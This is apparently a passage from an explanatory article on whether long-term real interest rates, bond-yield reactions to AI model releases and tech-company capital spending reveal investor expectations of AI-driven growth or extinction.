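1 + r ≥ (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is impatience and g is expected growth in consumption per person. If the rate were lower, people would try to borrow and spend more today, and their borrowing would push the rate up until the two sides were equal. For small numbers, this is close to

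r = ρ + θg

where θ (theta), the growth weight, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. It is one in this example. With impatience of 1 percent, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent, and explosive growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, because people save less when they think they may not live to spend the money. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by about 1 percentage point, just as an extra point of growth does. A high rate alone therefore can't show whether investors expect AI to increase growth or cause extinction.

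Economists' estimates of the growth weight range from about 0.5 to 5, so expected growth of 10 percent could imply an interest rate anywhere from 6 to 51 percent. But even 6 percent would be far above today's rates.

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices because AI could raise or lower share prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. The winning company might not be listed on a stock exchange, a government might seize its profits, and human extinction would make every share worthless.

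### Do interest rates follow growth in practice?

Chow and colleagues test the theory with inflation-linked bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so their yields (the yearly return at the current price) measure real interest rates fairly directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This evidence is weaker than the same number of independent data points would be, because the periods overlap and the four economies often boom or slump together.

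Chow and colleagues also use professional forecasts for 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, or 0.53 on average. At that average, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would lift the real rate by about 4 points, from 3 to 7 percent. If rates rose one-for-one with expected growth, they would reach 11 percent. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and the rest had other causes. For example, people who expect a long retirement save more, which lowers rates. Chow and colleagues argue that an acceleration as large as transformative AI would outweigh these other causes.

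The test should use long-term interest rates. Over a year or two, higher rates often precede slower growth rather than faster growth, because central banks raise rates to slow the economy.

Wachter and Wachter put the real yield on 30-year US government bonds at 2.7 percent around May 2026. With the simple formula, that implies expected growth of 1.7 percent a year. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* finds that one measure of real rates, the five-year rate that investors expect five years ahead, has risen by about 1 percentage point since early 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Part of that rise could reflect hopes for AI, but the measure tended to fall on days when companies released new AI models.

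In their original forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low long-term rates mean either that transformative AI is decades away or that markets are badly wrong. If markets are wrong, an investor who knew it could make a lot of money by betting against long-term bonds. A bond that makes one payment after 30 years would lose almost half its value if the 30-year real rate rose from 2.7 to 5 percent. But markets could stay wrong for some time, because the bet makes money only once other investors change their minds, and the profit would be useless if AI ends in disaster.

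### A small chance of a boom barely moves rates

Investors may instead be uncertain about future growth. The next table shows the 30-year real interest rate for different probabilities that growth will be 10 percent a year for 30 years rather than 2 percent. It again assumes impatience of 1 percent and a growth weight of one.

| Probability of 10% growth | Average of the two growth rates | 30-year real rate | Highest rate that any boom of this probability could produce |
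|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 11.0% | No limit |

A 10 percent chance of a boom raises the interest rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if the boom made everyone infinitely rich, the rate would rise by less than 0.4 points, because investors would still want bonds for the 90 percent of cases where it never comes. A 10 percent chance of extinction over the 30 years would also raise the rate by less than 0.4 points. Today's rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't regard decades of 10 percent growth as nearly certain, but poor evidence about whether they put the chance at 10 percent or at zero.

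Uncertainty can also lower rates. People who fear that AI might cost them their income save more as a precaution. If growth varies around its average in the usual bell-shaped way, the formula becomes

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²V

where V is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. With a growth weight of one, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points lowers the rate by just 0.02 points, while one of 20 lowers it by 2 points. News that raised both expected growth by 2 points and the standard deviation to 20 would leave the rate almost unchanged.

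### Bond prices around AI releases

Comparing bond yields just before and after AI news can remove some of the other influences on yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the theory, yields would rise after impressive releases if investors believed that AI would raise growth. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks.

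To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability of a change this large by chance was about 4 percent, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. For a window of 30 days, it was 13 percent, which is not statistically significant.

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17, where chance alone would produce a result this strong less than 1 percent of the time for the shorter window and 4 percent of the time for the longer one. The pattern remains when any single date is removed, but removing some combinations of two or three dates makes it statistically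 insignificant.

In a simple model like the one above, lower yields mean that investors became more pessimistic about growth or thought an extreme outcome was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release lowered expected annual growth by an average of 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Investors who initially expected 2 percent growth would then expect 0.5 percent. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations.

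Interest rates could stay low even if AI speeds up growth, because the people who gain from AI may not be the people who set bond prices. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, shareholders collect most of the gains, while people who fear for their wages buy safe bonds. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points.

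Rich people also tend to save more of their income, so a stock market boom could increase savings and push rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean lower expected growth. They argue that faster growth would make government debt easier to repay and therefore safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. If this were the main reason yields fell, we would expect the price of insurance against a US government default to fall too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price.

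According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Faster AI progress alone would not explain these opposite reactions. The release studies are therefore fairly good evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but they don't show whether investors expect faster growth.

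Growth may also take a form that doesn't make extra money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If AI created treatments that added decades of healthy life, even rich people might want more money in the future and would keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates might not rise in that case, though rates would still rise if investors expected extinction.

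### High expected growth with a low safe rate

Wachter and Wachter start from what companies spend rather than from bond prices. They ask how productive AI would have to be for the five large technology companies to avoid losing money on their data centres. The calculation has three steps:

1. Before the boom, the companies spent 155 billion dollars a year. If that just replaced equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, their equipment was worth 620 billion.
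2. From 2024 to 2027, actual and expected spending adds up to 2,452 billion dollars, about four times that amount.
3. In the model, companies expand their equipment in proportion to productivity, and then replace what wears out. Spending this much makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold.

Changing the estimate for 2027 changes the result only a little. If the companies spent 755 billion that year, as in 2026, the implied rise would be 2.4-fold, and at 381 billion it would still be twofold. The result depends much more on the assumption that the companies, taken together, are right. Each may be building for a market that only one of them can win, or all of them may be too optimistic, as companies were about fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s.

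Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another equally large jump in 2029 and again in 2030. The table shows AI's effect on US GDP and on the safe interest rate. The interest rates are based on the assumptions that the AI sector's share of the economy stays constant after 2030 and that the chance of a later jump is 4 percent each year.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | Points a year over 7 years | Change in safe rate |
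|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 6.8 | +0.5 |

Wachter and Wachter list the last case as 8.3 points a year because they divide 58.2 by seven instead of compounding. The average of the three gains, weighted by their probabilities, is about 26 percent, or 3.3 points a year. That is roughly three times the high estimate for climate change, but it depends heavily on the 50 percent probability, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty and did not base on evidence.

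Even if the AI sector eventually made up the whole economy, the safe rate would rise by only about half a point. In that version, each jump nearly doubles people's consumption, and a 4 percent yearly chance of one adds 3.7 points to expected growth. The safe rate rises by less than the 3.7 points the simple formula would give because the jumps are rare and Wachter and Wachter assume that people strongly dislike risk, so people still want safe bonds in case no jump comes. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points instead.

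Deriving the 4 percent from share prices is one of the weaker steps. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors demand a return 5 percentage points higher on shares than on safe bonds, which implies that dividends will grow about 7 percent a year. If investors demanded only 3 points more, the implied growth would be less than 5 percent. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits. The model is therefore better evidence that low interest rates are compatible with a boom than that investors expect one.

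### What the tests could rule out, and when

How soon GDP figures can settle anything depends on the size of the effect. Suppose yearly growth normally varies by about 1.5 points around its average. An effect stands out clearly once it is twice the uncertainty in the average, which takes about

years = (3 ÷ effect in points a year)²

| Effect | Points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
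| Climate change, upper end of the likely range | 0.3 | 100 |
| AI, Anthropic's modest scenario | 0.5 | 36 |
| Climate change, high estimate | 1.0 | 9 |
| AI, Anthropic's substantial scenario | 2.3 | 2 |
| AI, Anthropic's extreme scenario | 8.4 | Less than 1 |

This is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone knows what growth would have been without the effect. People will probably never be able to tell from GDP figures alone whether the modest scenario was right, and will have to look at particular firms and industries instead. The substantial scenario should be visible in the figures for 2028 and 2029, which arrive by early 2030. The extreme scenario can be proved wrong sooner, because if AI has raised GDP by no more than 5 percent by the end of 2028, it would have to add another 26 percent in 2029 alone to reach that scenario's level.

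Labour's share of income could show even earlier whether the extreme scenario is on track. In that scenario the share falls by an average of more than 4 percentage points a year, so if it is still close to 53 percent at the end of 2028, the scenario is very unlikely to happen on schedule. A steep fall would be harder to interpret, since profits can rise for reasons other than AI.

Spending plans for 2027 can be checked in early 2028, when the large technology companies report what they spent. A sharp cut would suggest that they no longer expect the productivity gains that Wachter and Wachter infer. It would also lower GDP growth immediately, even if AI kept improving, so the end of a construction boom would not prove that AI had failed.

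None of these results would rule out explosive growth in the 2040s. Current yields on long-term bonds, which cover that period, indicate that investors are probably not nearly certain of it. If the 30-year real rate rose to about 5 percent without a clear cause such as heavy government borrowing, the simple formula would suggest that investors saw a roughly 50 percent chance of decades of 10 percent growth, or a similar chance of extinction.
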